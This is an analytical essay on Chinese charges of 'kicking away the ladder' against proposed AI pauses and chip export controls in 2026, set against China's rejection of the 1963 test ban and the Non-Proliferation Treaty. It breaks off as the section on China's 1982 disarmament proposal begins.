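# Chinese objections to freezes on nuclear and AI capabilities: the charge of kicking away the ladder

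## What the charge of "kicking away the ladder" means

"Kicking away the ladder" is the charge that a country is proposing rules that would deny the countries below it the means by which it rose. China made this kind of charge against the nuclear treaties of the 1960s, and Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars now make much the same charge against American plans to limit artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, for instance, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown of AI development and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's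 AI development* (2026).

It is unclear from Guo's sentence whether he objected to the slowdown, the chip restrictions or both. The difference matters because restricting only the follower can widen its gap with the leader, while a slowdown for everyone can narrow it.

### Kinds of limit

A capability freeze, broadly defined, is any rule that stops or caps the growth of a technical capability, whether for everyone or only for some. Several quite different kinds of rules fit this definition.

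A pause is a temporary halt, usually to the training of new models. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or stop together, provided that each could check on the others. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University, compares the two proposals.

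A compute threshold is a number of training operations, such as 10^26, above which a legal duty applies. The duty may be only to report the training run or test the model, so a threshold by itself need not stop anyone. Under licensing, nobody may carry on the activity until an authority grants permission, so much depends on who sits in the authority. An export control is a national rule that requires a licence before a good, technology or service may go to a foreign party. It binds the home country's sellers, but the foreign buyer loses the capability. As an example, Fudan's researchers cite a US Commerce Department order of June 12, 2026, which required Anthropic to cut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all customers.

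Much of the argument depends on a distinction that applies across these instruments, between a standstill and a common ceiling. A standstill stops each party where it is and so preserves existing differences, while a common ceiling sets one maximum for all and lets those below it keep advancing. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader is at 100 on some scale of capability and a follower is at 80, and that each gains 2 points a month. The follower is then ten months behind. Six months later, the position would be as follows.

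| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in months, at 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 112 | 92 | 20 | 10 |
| Standstill | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Common ceiling at 100 | 100 | 92 | 8 | 4 |
| Export control that halves the follower's pace | 112 | 86 | 26 | 13 |

The standstill leaves the follower as far behind as it would have been if both sides had kept developing at the same speed. It puts the follower at a disadvantage only if the follower had been catching up. At 3 points a month, the follower would have reached 98 and cut the gap to 14, which the standstill prevents. Any claim that a freeze "preserves" inequality therefore depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

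The level of a ceiling matters too. A ceiling of 130 would bind nobody for fifteen months, and the leader would reach it ten months before the follower. As worded, the 2023 letter proposed a common ceiling, since developers below GPT-4 in any country could have kept training up to that level. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 is closer to a standstill among the leading laboratories.

### From List to Chang

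The image comes from an argument about tariffs. In *The Insular Supremacy and the Continental Powers*, a chapter of his *National System of Political Economy*, Friedrich List (1841) set out the maxims by which he thought England had grown rich: import raw materials, export manufactures, protect home industry and shipping, and open markets only where England gained more than it lost. List wrote that English ministers had once professed these maxims openly, but that in Adam Smith's day they added another, which was to hide the policy behind the language of universal free trade so that foreigners would not copy it. He compared this to someone who reaches the top and then "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up".

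The charge included an accusation of concealment from the start. List's main example was a 1786 speech in which William Pitt, the British prime minister, recommended a trade treaty with France, arguing that nature had suited France to farming and wine and England to manufacturing. List thought Pitt had aimed the speech at inexperienced French statesmen and deliberately left out how England had actually prospered.

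The same chapter contains a milder answer, which List attributes to Joseph de Villèle, the French prime minister of the 1820s. George Canning, the British foreign secretary, had come to Paris to urge France to lower its trade barriers as Britain was doing. Villèle supposedly replied that more foreign competition suited England because its industry was advanced, that French manufactures still needed protection, and that he would follow Canning's example once French industry had matured. The policy's different effects on countries at different stages were reason enough for France to wait, and Villèle could make this argument without accusing Canning of anything.

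In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang extended List's remark about England to almost all of today's rich countries. He argued that they built their industries behind tariffs and subsidies, Britain and the United States most aggressively, and now press free trade and strict patent law on poor countries. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and the Netherlands abolished its own in 1869 and did not reintroduce one until 1912. Chang also pointed to slower growth in developing countries, where the annual rise in income per head fell from 3% in 1960–80 to 1.5% in the next two decades, when pressure to adopt the policies favored by rich countries grew.

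Chang moves abruptly from this record to a motive. He grants that the people who recommend these policies believe in them absolutely, then writes that "we can only conclude" that rich countries are trying to kick away the ladder, and finally regrets that they cannot see their own long-run interest in letting others grow. Sincere belief in the policies is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attempt to hold others down. The history he tells is better evidence of hypocrisy than of intent.

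In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Douglas Irwin, a trade economist at Dartmouth College, objected that Chang had mistaken correlation for cause (Irwin 2004). The United States had high literacy, secure property rights and a huge internal market, so it might have grown in spite of its tariffs. Irwin also objected that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded, which he compared to studying only the smokers who lived long. He added that poor countries could still protect their industries, because an article in the world trade rules allows it.

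Two of these objections carry over to freezes on technology. The first is that the leaders may not have risen by the means the rule forbids, and the second is that the rule may not keep others from using those means. On both counts, a binding ban on nuclear tests or very large training runs fits the image of the ladder better than trade advice does. The leaders plainly did rise by testing bombs and training ever larger models, and a ban that everyone obeyed would stop others from doing the same, whereas trade advice only discourages them.

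In another respect the metaphor fits less well. In List's account, England discarded tariffs it no longer needed. A leading AI developer that accepts a pause gives up something it is still using, while a country that only restricts exports loses some sales but keeps developing its own AI. The metaphor therefore fits export controls much better than a pause.

### The Chinese words for it

When Chinese speakers object to American limits, they talk about hegemony (霸权), monopoly (垄断), containment (遏制) and discrimination (歧视), and seldom mention a ladder. The first three terms appear within a few lines of each other in a comment on Amodei's essay published by the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper. Beijing Daily reposted it as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Aimed at China's AI! America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script". The comment describes the proposal's "real purpose"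 (真正目的) as containing China's AI through technical barriers and a monopoly over rules, preserving Washington's "monopoly hegemony", and shutting China out of global AI governance. The term discrimination is used more often in the nuclear disputes, where it refers to a treaty that gives different classes of states different rights.

This vocabulary predates the argument about pauses, and its use extends beyond the press. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Tongji University put "technology containment" in the Chinese title of *The Belt and Road Initiative and China's Breakthrough*, a study of how China can soften the effect of American trade and technology controls. In May 2025 a trade researcher, Li Yong, told the Global Times that American guidance against the use of Huawei's AI chips showed "hegemonic thinking" and violated the norms of free trade. List had objected to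 a leading country preaching free trade to countries that needed protection, whereas Li objects to one restricting trade. Both complaints rest on the idea that the leading country picks whichever rule keeps others down.

Chinese officials know the ladder image, and one has used it to defend China. On September 9, 2026, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about comments that China was "pulling up the ladder" for other countries of the Global South. Mao answered that China never does so and "has long been building up ladders" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). In *How 'China Squeeze' Narrative Was Manufactured*, Liang and Zhang (2026) trace the accusation to the Peterson Institute, an American think tank which argued that Chinese manufacturing crowds out industry in poorer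 countries, and to the journal *Foreign Affairs*, which picked up the argument.

On the same day, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The ministry was responding to an American complaint about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It said that Washington aimed to keep its monopoly in computing power and data and to stop other countries from sharing in the gains of AI, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is almost exactly List's argument, but without the ladder metaphor. "Ladder-kicking" is therefore an analyst's label for what these speakers argue, and the phrase should not be attributed to them.

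### The argument in four premises

Spelled out in full, the ladder-kicking charge runs like this:

1. The parties start unequal.
2. The limit preserves or widens that inequality.
3. The proposer knows this and wants it.
4. The stated safety reason does not justify the limit.

Therefore those behind should refuse it.

Hardly any Chinese statement contains all four steps, and the official ones are hard to reconcile with the claim of unequal starting points. When American officials threatened sanctions over distillation in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce replied with *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which stressed how quickly Chinese models follow American ones and described some of them as already world-leading. A country that has nearly caught up has less to lose from a freeze. The ministry's September statement avoids this problem by placing the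 inequality in computing power and data. That position is more careful because two countries may have similar models today but very different means of building the next ones.

Whether a limit preserves inequality depends on its design and, as the figures above show, on what would happen without it, so the answer can't be inferred from the proposer's nationality.

Chinese commentators can cite Amodei's own words to support the claim about intent. He wrote that his measures against China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The measures were restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The line is clear evidence of what he intended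 those measures to do. It does not establish that he wanted the worldwide slowdown for the same reason, though he proposed both in one essay and it is easy to see why readers in Beijing took them together. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking both China's cooperation and a wider American lead. The two aims are logically compatible, since a negotiator may want to bargain from strength, but they create a conflict of incentives because China has to ask how large an American lead it would be agreeing to freeze.

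The Chinese position on the safety argument is milder than its tone suggests. The Global Times comment accepts that AI's rapid development has brought safety risks and the danger of losing control, and calls these a problem for all humanity. The disagreement is about whether such risks justify these particular limits. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher at a Shenzhen AI institute who once worked with Amodei, told the same newspaper that AI companies gain by making their technology look more dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure. He too wanted long-term risks taken seriously.

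Of the four steps, the one about intent gets the most public attention, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If a limit entrenches an unequal position and no good reason supports it, those behind should refuse it even if the proposer means well. A sufficient safety reason would defeat the conclusion even if the proposer were selfish.

### Unequal texts, unequal effects and false motives

Speakers on both sides often treat three complaints as one, though each requires different evidence. A line of cars on a mountain road illustrates the differences. The driver in front proposes a speed limit.

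Suppose first that she proposes a limit of 100 kilometres an hour for the car in front and 60 for the rest. The other drivers can object that the text itself gives the parties different rights, which anyone can verify by reading it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal in this way because it reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a device before January 1, 1967. The order of June 2026 was too, because it distinguished US nationals from everyone else. An unequal rule can be justified, as when an ambulance is allowed to exceed the speed limit, but whoever wants the exception has to justify it.

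Suppose she now proposes a limit of 60 for everybody. The same rule applies to every driver but affects them differently. She keeps her place at the head of the line, and a driver with a faster car loses the chance to pass her. Whether this complaint is justified depends on facts about the cars and the distances between them, and the answer may surprise the person making it. If the rule instead bars everyone from going beyond the next village until morning, the cars behind catch up overnight. The two rules again show the difference between a standstill and a common ceiling, and Villèle's reply to Canning is relevant here too.

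Finally, she may warn of ice around the bend when her real aim is to arrive first. This complaint concerns her honesty. Evidence for it would be that she knows the road is dry, that she opposed speed limits while she was further back, or that she speeds up once the others have slowed. Fudan's researchers offer evidence of this sort against Anthropic. The company filed draft papers for a stock market listing on June 1, 2026, called for a pause three days later, and released new models on June 9. They add that Amodei's name is missing from the 2023 letter. This evidence is suggestive but compatible with honest alarm. Anthropic had said that a single laboratory would achieve little by stopping alone, so its failure to do so proves little about what it believes.

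If developing a capability further really is dangerous, every country should slow down, even if the leading country that proposes the limit also wants to stay ahead. Countries that are behind may benefit too, since they would have faced the same danger. Whether the limit is justified therefore depends on whether the danger is real, and the fact that the leader benefits doesn't make the limit wrong.

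The motive of whoever proposes a limit still matters when they may be the only one who can see the danger. Others must then rely on their word, and their interest in the outcome is a reason to discount it. This applies to warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models yet built. Anthropic's case for its June proposal rested partly on figures from inside the company, such as the share of its code that its own model had written, and Fudan's researchers remark that the same figures advertise its strength to investors. The sensible response to such doubts is to check the claims, by asking for the data or sending an inspector, while refusing the limit outright needs separate grounds.

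Even if the ice is real, the driver's limit may not be the right one. If waiting for the others before the bend would be just as safe as freezing the order of the cars, the followers can agree that the road is dangerous and still reject the driver's rule. Much of the Chinese case makes most sense as an objection to the terms. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports a post on Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, whose writer demanded that all participants jointly draw a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".

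The party accused of kicking away the ladder can be a country or a company. In the Global Times comment, the United States is ahead and China is behind. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the same newspaper that Amodei was defending his company's lead against cheaper Chinese open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt. Americans make the accusation against the company too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect its position. A rule might protect one firm's lead without helping its country, or help the country at the firm's expense, as a ban on sales abroad does.

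### Who speaks for China

Statements from the ministries carry the most weight. The foreign ministry states the government's position to the world, usually in brief, general answers at press conferences. In his reply to Amodei, Guo did not claim that a pause would preserve American hegemony. Mao Ning did not name any country in June 2026 when she said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", in remarks that Xinhua published as *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The commerce ministry deals with trade and export controls, and it uses harsher language because it can retaliate. In its September statement on distillation, it promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. It also offered talks on an equal footing, and that offer is as much a part of the official position as the threat.

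Yuyuantantian is a less authoritative source. Bloomberg describes it as an account that often signals official thinking. The authorities can use such an account to try out a demand without being bound by it.

The Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily* and is known for its combative nationalism. The Straits Times, in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), treated the Global Times comment on Amodei's essay as an editorial by a state-backed paper. That is about the right weight to give it, because the authorities permit and probably welcome the sentiment, but no negotiator has to act on it. Foreign reports quote the paper heavily because it is blunt and available in English, so the sharpest version of the Chinese objection has the least authority behind it.

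University experts cannot commit the government to a position, but they explain their reasoning, and some of them advise the government. Xiao has argued in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that raising barriers to entry in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. The Fudan analysis is more detailed than any ministry statement on the subject, and it relies largely on American critics. One of them, the industry analyst Holger Mueller, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape or to slow its rivals while it made room for itself.

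In its coverage of Amodei's essay, the Global Times relied on a commentator and two researchers for its account of the harm to Chinese firms. It quoted no Chinese AI companies, although they know best how a chip restriction or a cap on training would hurt them and have the most obvious stake in the issue.

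## China's rejection of the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1963–1981

On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Chinese government had already denounced it on July 31 as a fraud on the people of the world. China carried out its own first nuclear test a little over a year later. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of that test, restated the charge that the three powers wanted to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and tie the hands of everyone else, while they remained free to test underground and to make, stockpile and use the weapons.

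The 1963 statement also contained a counter-proposal, which Premier Zhou Enlai sent to heads of government on August 2. In the text printed by Peking Review (1963), every country would renounce making, testing, stockpiling, trading and using nuclear weapons, and would destroy all existing ones. Four measures would come first: closing military bases on foreign soil, setting up nuclear-free zones, ending all trade in the weapons and in the data for making them, and stopping all tests, including those underground. If every country had accepted, the superpowers would have lost their arsenals, while China would have lost only a bomb it had not yet tested. The proposal did not provide for inspection.

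Inspection was the point on which the three powers had failed to agree. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces five years of talks on a complete ban. Underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 American officials thought eight to ten visits a year would be enough, and Kennedy would have considered five or six, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than two or three. In September 1963 Zhou told Kenyan visitors that the three powers' talk of proceeding step by step sounded good but was a deception, according to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1963). The negotiating history is not that simple, but it does show that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in order to stay ahead, and accepted the partial treaty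 only on conditions that included further tests.

The partial ban also had a good rationale that Chinese officials did not address, which was that atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American government estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths from cancer in the United States. But ending atmospheric tests burdened newcomers more than the three signatories, which had carried out 231 of them between 1953 and 1958 alone. A newcomer that obeyed the treaty would have to develop its first bomb through underground tests, which were more expensive. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognized that a determined country could still do this, so the treaty did not fully kick away the ladder in List's sense.

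### The target of the test ban

Chinese officials believed that the test ban treaty's real target was China. On July 22, 1963, while negotiations continued in Moscow, the official New China News Agency accused Washington of seeking Soviet help to keep China from becoming a nuclear power (New Zealand Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*). In August Peking Radio described the treaty as an attempt to bind China "hand and foot". A US State Department spokesman denied this on August 15, saying that the treaty was "international co-operation for peace and not collusion against anyone" and that Washington and Moscow had no specific agreement on stopping the spread of nuclear arms (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*).

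American documents declassified since then support much of the Chinese suspicion. Burr and Montford call China a central consideration in Kennedy's pursuit of a test ban. His officials had discussed ways to prevent a Chinese bomb, including military action, and had settled on a treaty with Moscow as the best way to pressure China or at least isolate it. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes an April 1963 study in which the Joint Chiefs considered how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a ban, with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants. In June, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a White House meeting on the coming talks in his diary. According to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities*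 (2014), the State Department's published record left out the entry's passage about an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities.

Kennedy then told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to explore joint action against the Chinese programme. Historians disagree about whether he had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, and argued that the Chinese would be more restrained once they had the bomb. The spokesman's denial was accurate in that the two governments had agreed on nothing against China, but it was misleading about what Washington had wanted. China was also not the only target, since Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany.

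China's leaders had a particular grievance against Moscow. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had secretly agreed to help them build nuclear weapons. In June 1959, by the Chinese account, it broke the agreement and refused to hand over a sample bomb and the data for making one. Sinha's *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (1964), a confidential paper for India's foreign ministry, lists Moscow's talks with Washington on stopping proliferation among the reasons for the break. If that is right, arms control between the superpowers had already helped deprive China of its main source of nuclear assistance four years before the test ban treaty.

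China exploded its first bomb on October 16, 1964, and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France, which also refused to sign the test ban, conducted 50 between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. In its 1964 statement the Chinese government promised never to use nuclear weapons first and asked the other nuclear powers to renounce their use as a first step towards abolition. According to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, an American ambassador later asked whether China would consider a mutual promise of no first use in connection with the test ban. China had itself sought such a pledge, but in June 1966 the paper rejected this version as a fraud to draw China into the treaty, the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban* reported.

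### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with the possession of nuclear weapons rather than testing. The United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft in August 1967, revised it under pressure from allies and non-aligned countries, and opened the treaty for signature on July 1, 1968. It came into force in March 1970. Its main terms, taken from *Text of the Treaty* by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), are as follows.

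| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help unarmed states to make them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | Owe no inspection of their own facilities; may export nuclear material to unarmed states only under safeguards | Must accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities; the same rule on exports |
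| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a duty to facilitate exchange | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament | The same |
| IX | States that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 | Every other state |

Under Article III, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. An unarmed member therefore gives up some privacy as well as the weapon. In return it gets access to civilian technology and, more importantly, some assurance that unarmed neighbours who join will stay unarmed too. For countries afraid of a regional arms race, that assurance may matter more than anything the armed states promise.

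The armed states promise little. Article I bars them from giving their bombs away, which few governments want to do anyway. Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline, no numbers and no penalty. The American and Soviet draft of August 1967 had no disarmament article, and Mexico proposed one that September. Mexico and other unarmed states feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status", in the words of the American documents behind the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018). The treaty was more unequal than that phrase suggests, because it froze only the unarmed states, at zero weapons, and let the armed states go on building as many as they liked. Under Article VIII, each armed member can also veto any amendment.

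### The *People's Daily* commentary

The UN General Assembly commended the treaty on June 12, 1968, with 95 votes in favour. The *People's Daily* responded the next day with an article signed only "Commentator", which Peking Review (1968), an English-language weekly for foreign readers, reprinted in issue no. 25. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, and much of the article is abuse of "U.S. imperialists" and "Soviet revisionists", but it also contains several distinct arguments of uneven quality.

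The commentator's main charge was that the treaty amounted to a demand that other countries accept the American and Soviet nuclear monopoly for ever. The 1968 text did not make the treaty permanent. Members were to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and any of them could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. But in 1995 the members, including China, which had joined in 1992, extended the treaty indefinitely.

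His complaint about unequal duties is easier to verify. He compared the superpowers to the magistrates in an old saying who may burn down houses while common people may not even light lamps. He said the superpowers could produce and stockpile nuclear weapons and add to their bases, while unarmed states lost the right to develop such weapons in self-defence. This is a correct reading of Articles I and II. He added that unarmed states would face restrictions even on peaceful uses of atomic energy. That claim is too broad, because Article IV guarantees those uses, but only unarmed states were subject to the inspections and had to give up nuclear explosives for civil engineering. Brazil objected to the ban on such explosives as an affront to its sovereignty.

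Non-Maoists also disliked the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of member. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) record that Italian officials complained of "second-class status", and that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, refused to give up the option of a bomb while India faced a threat from China.

The commentator's strongest argument concerned the protection of countries that renounced nuclear weapons. The armed states did not promise not to use nuclear weapons against them. American officials had debated such a promise among themselves, but the treaty did not include it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead offered to aid unarmed members under nuclear attack or threat, and the Security Council welcomed the offer on June 19 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The commentator exaggerated in calling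 this a trick to turn other countries into "protectorates", but the guarantee was obviously flawed because the guarantors held vetoes in the Council. An unarmed state could not count on the Council's help if one of them attacked it.

China's last argument was that the treaty was part of a plot to encircle it, because the superpowers would extend their "nuclear umbrella" to India and other neighbours. American planners had considered security guarantees to calm India's fears of China. But they wanted India to feel safe enough to do without a bomb, and that was surely better for China than a nuclear-armed India. As drafting went on, the hardest disputes were over West Germany and who would inspect Western Europe's reactors. The evidence of an anti-Chinese purpose is much weaker for this treaty than for the 1963 test ban.

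### Why China refused a treaty that favoured it

The commentator never mentioned that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have counted China as a nuclear-weapon state, because China had exploded a bomb more than two years before the cut-off date in Article IX. As a member, China could have kept its weapons, built more and avoided compulsory inspection, while members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. Self-interest is enough to explain why China refused the test ban in 1963, since the ban would have stopped it from testing in the way it intended, but its refusal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 needs another explanation.

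Chinese officials put their objections in ideological terms. They held that imperialists with a nuclear monopoly would use it for blackmail, and that only a bomb in other hands would restrain them. *Chinese Views on the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1966) notes that a Chinese newspaper had made a similar point as early as 1951. Yet the same government had been flexible when it suited. In May 1958 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, supported a suspension of nuclear tests, and in June 1960 China backed a Soviet plan for comprehensive disarmament. Between 1960 and 1963 China's relations with Moscow changed, although Marxist theory did not.

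The quarrel with the Soviet Union better explains the timing and tone of China's rejection. Mao's government saw a former ally negotiating with China's main enemy over which countries could have the bomb, and Moscow was openly dismissive of Chinese ambitions. A Soviet statement of August 1963 predicted that two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy without solving anything (NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*). Signing a treaty that the Soviet Union had helped draft would have meant accepting Soviet leadership on nuclear weapons, the most sensitive issue.

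Taiwan mattered too, though for a shorter time. Its Nationalist government held China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971 and voted for the resolution of June 1968. Beijing had no part in the 18-nation committee in Geneva that negotiated the treaty, and its diplomats were reluctant to attend anything the UN convened. When Indonesia's foreign minister suggested in October 1964 that China might come to the disarmament conference in Geneva, the Chinese ambassador reacted negatively for that reason, as his embassy reported in *Subandrio Met with Ambassador Yao for a Discussion on Nuclear Test* (1964). This explains why China took no part in the 1960s, but not why it still did not join during the next ten years, when Beijing held the seat.

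China's hope of leading the Third World lasted longer. Zhou told the Kenyans that the nuclear powers meant to blackmail weak countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The same Indonesian minister said that China's test would contribute to world peace. But Third World governments were less receptive than Chinese officials hoped, and more than a hundred countries signed the test ban. According to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, when China asked Pakistan, a friendly state, to stay out or at least to sign with conditions, the Pakistani envoy answered that staying out would raise legal and technical difficulties.

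The split with Moscow and the appeal to poorer countries are the explanations that best fit the whole period. China also lost little by staying out. Japan and West Germany joined in the 1970s even though China had not, so China got much of the treaty's benefit without signing. It remained free to export nuclear technology as it chose, and it could keep denouncing a privilege that it would have had to accept as a member.

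### The 1970s and the Latin American zone

After 1971 Chinese diplomats could make their case inside the United Nations, but China's policy hardly changed. It joined neither treaty and continued to test in the atmosphere. It did accept one agreement that required other countries, but not China, to forgo nuclear weapons.

Latin American governments opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in February 1967. Its members promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to keep the testing, manufacture and acquisition of nuclear weapons out of their territories, according to the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026). In a separate protocol, the nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. China signed the protocol in 1973 and ratified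 it in 1974.

The duties under Tlatelolco are as unequal as those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since Mexico may not have a bomb and China may. China probably found Tlatelolco acceptable because, unlike with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that gave up the weapons had written the rules themselves and got from the armed states the promise of non-use that the commentator of 1968 had found missing. China's proposal of July 1963 had also included a Latin American zone and required the nuclear powers to take on obligations towards it. Signing was easy for China, which had already promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but its signature shows that Chinese leaders could accept unequal duties when the terms were right.

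### Whether China wanted more nuclear states

Critics at the time suspected that China simply wanted the bomb to spread, and they could quote Chen Yi. In September 1965 a correspondent of the London *Times* asked him whether China would share its nuclear knowledge. Chen (1966), in *Vice-Premier Chen Yi Answers Questions Put by Correspondents*, said he hoped that African and Asian countries would make atom bombs themselves, and that "it would be better for a greater number of countries" to have them. China had given the reasoning for this in its 1964 statement, arguing that those who have the bomb are haughty towards those who don't, and that once their opponents have it too, blackmail will lose its force and abolition will become more likely. This argument that proliferation leads to disarmament depends on the weapons making everyone more cautious, and the statement contains no evidence that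 they would.

In the same answer, Chen turned down requests for help with manufacturing bombs as "not realistic", but said China would assist with reactors and other peaceful uses. The 1963 proposal would have banned all trade in nuclear weapons and technical data. According to *Chinese Views on the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1965 rumour that China planned to give Indonesia enough enriched uranium for a test was unsubstantiated.

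Chinese officials also objected strongly to the prospect of America's allies getting nuclear weapons. In 1958 Chen Yi gave the danger of a nuclear-armed Japan as one of his reasons for supporting disarmament. The 1964 statement attacked an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force because it would put weapons into West German hands. These objections are hard to reconcile with a general right of self-defence, unless that right depends on whose side a country is on. Before 1982, China welcomed proliferation in principle for friendly or non-aligned states, opposed it for America's allies, and declared that it would not help anyone build a bomb.

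Sinha thought China deliberately made its disarmament proposals so radical that they could only fail, then used the failure to justify its own arsenal. He was writing for a government that had lost a border war to China in 1962, so his suspicion is unsurprising, but he had good evidence. In October 1963 Chen told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were the mark of a first-class power and that China needed tests for its prestige. According to The Press' *Bomb for China* (1963), he added that China must have modern weapons even if it had to go without trousers. A country that wants the bomb for its rank still has that reason when the superpowers' threats recede. China's complaint about monopoly could still be sincere, because people who resent others' rank often want to share it.

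### What the superpowers did with their arsenals

The commentator had predicted that the treaty would do nothing to stop the superpowers from building more weapons, and over the next twelve years he was right. The American stockpile had peaked in 1967 at about 31,000 warheads and fell to about 24,000 by 1980, mostly because the United States retired older types. Over roughly the same period the Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 10,000 to about 30,000, by outside estimates. The combined total rose by more than a third, and underground tests became routine. The two governments did negotiate, as Article VI required, and in 1972 they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. But they did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both added more.

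His further claim, that the treaty had greatly increased the nuclear threat to other countries, is much harder to defend. The Soviet build-up began before 1968 and would presumably have continued without any treaty. Meanwhile, the bomb spread more slowly than governments had feared. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire the bomb, but only five more did in the next four decades. Scholars disagree about how much of this slower spread is due to the treaty and how much to countries' domestic politics.

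The warhead figures also complicate the charge of monopoly. In 1968 the Soviet Union had about a third as many warheads as the United States, and by 1980 it had more. The treaty set no limit on the arsenals of the countries that Article IX defined as nuclear-weapon states, so one of them could catch up with the leader and pass it. As a member, China could have tried to do the same. The treaty did bar states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but most of those states had agreed to it.

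## Why China joined the treaty in 1992

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same text when China joined it on March 9, 1992 as when the *People's Daily* attacked it in 1968. It still divided its members into two classes and set no deadline for disarmament. The reasons for China's change of mind must therefore lie outside the text, in China's own circumstances or in what other countries had done. The change took about ten years, and early in that period China proposed its own plan for limiting nuclear weapons.

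### The 1982 proposal

On June 11, 1982, the Chinese foreign minister, Huang Hua, presented the plan to a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. As recorded in the United Nations' *8th Plenary Meeting* (1982), its terms were these:

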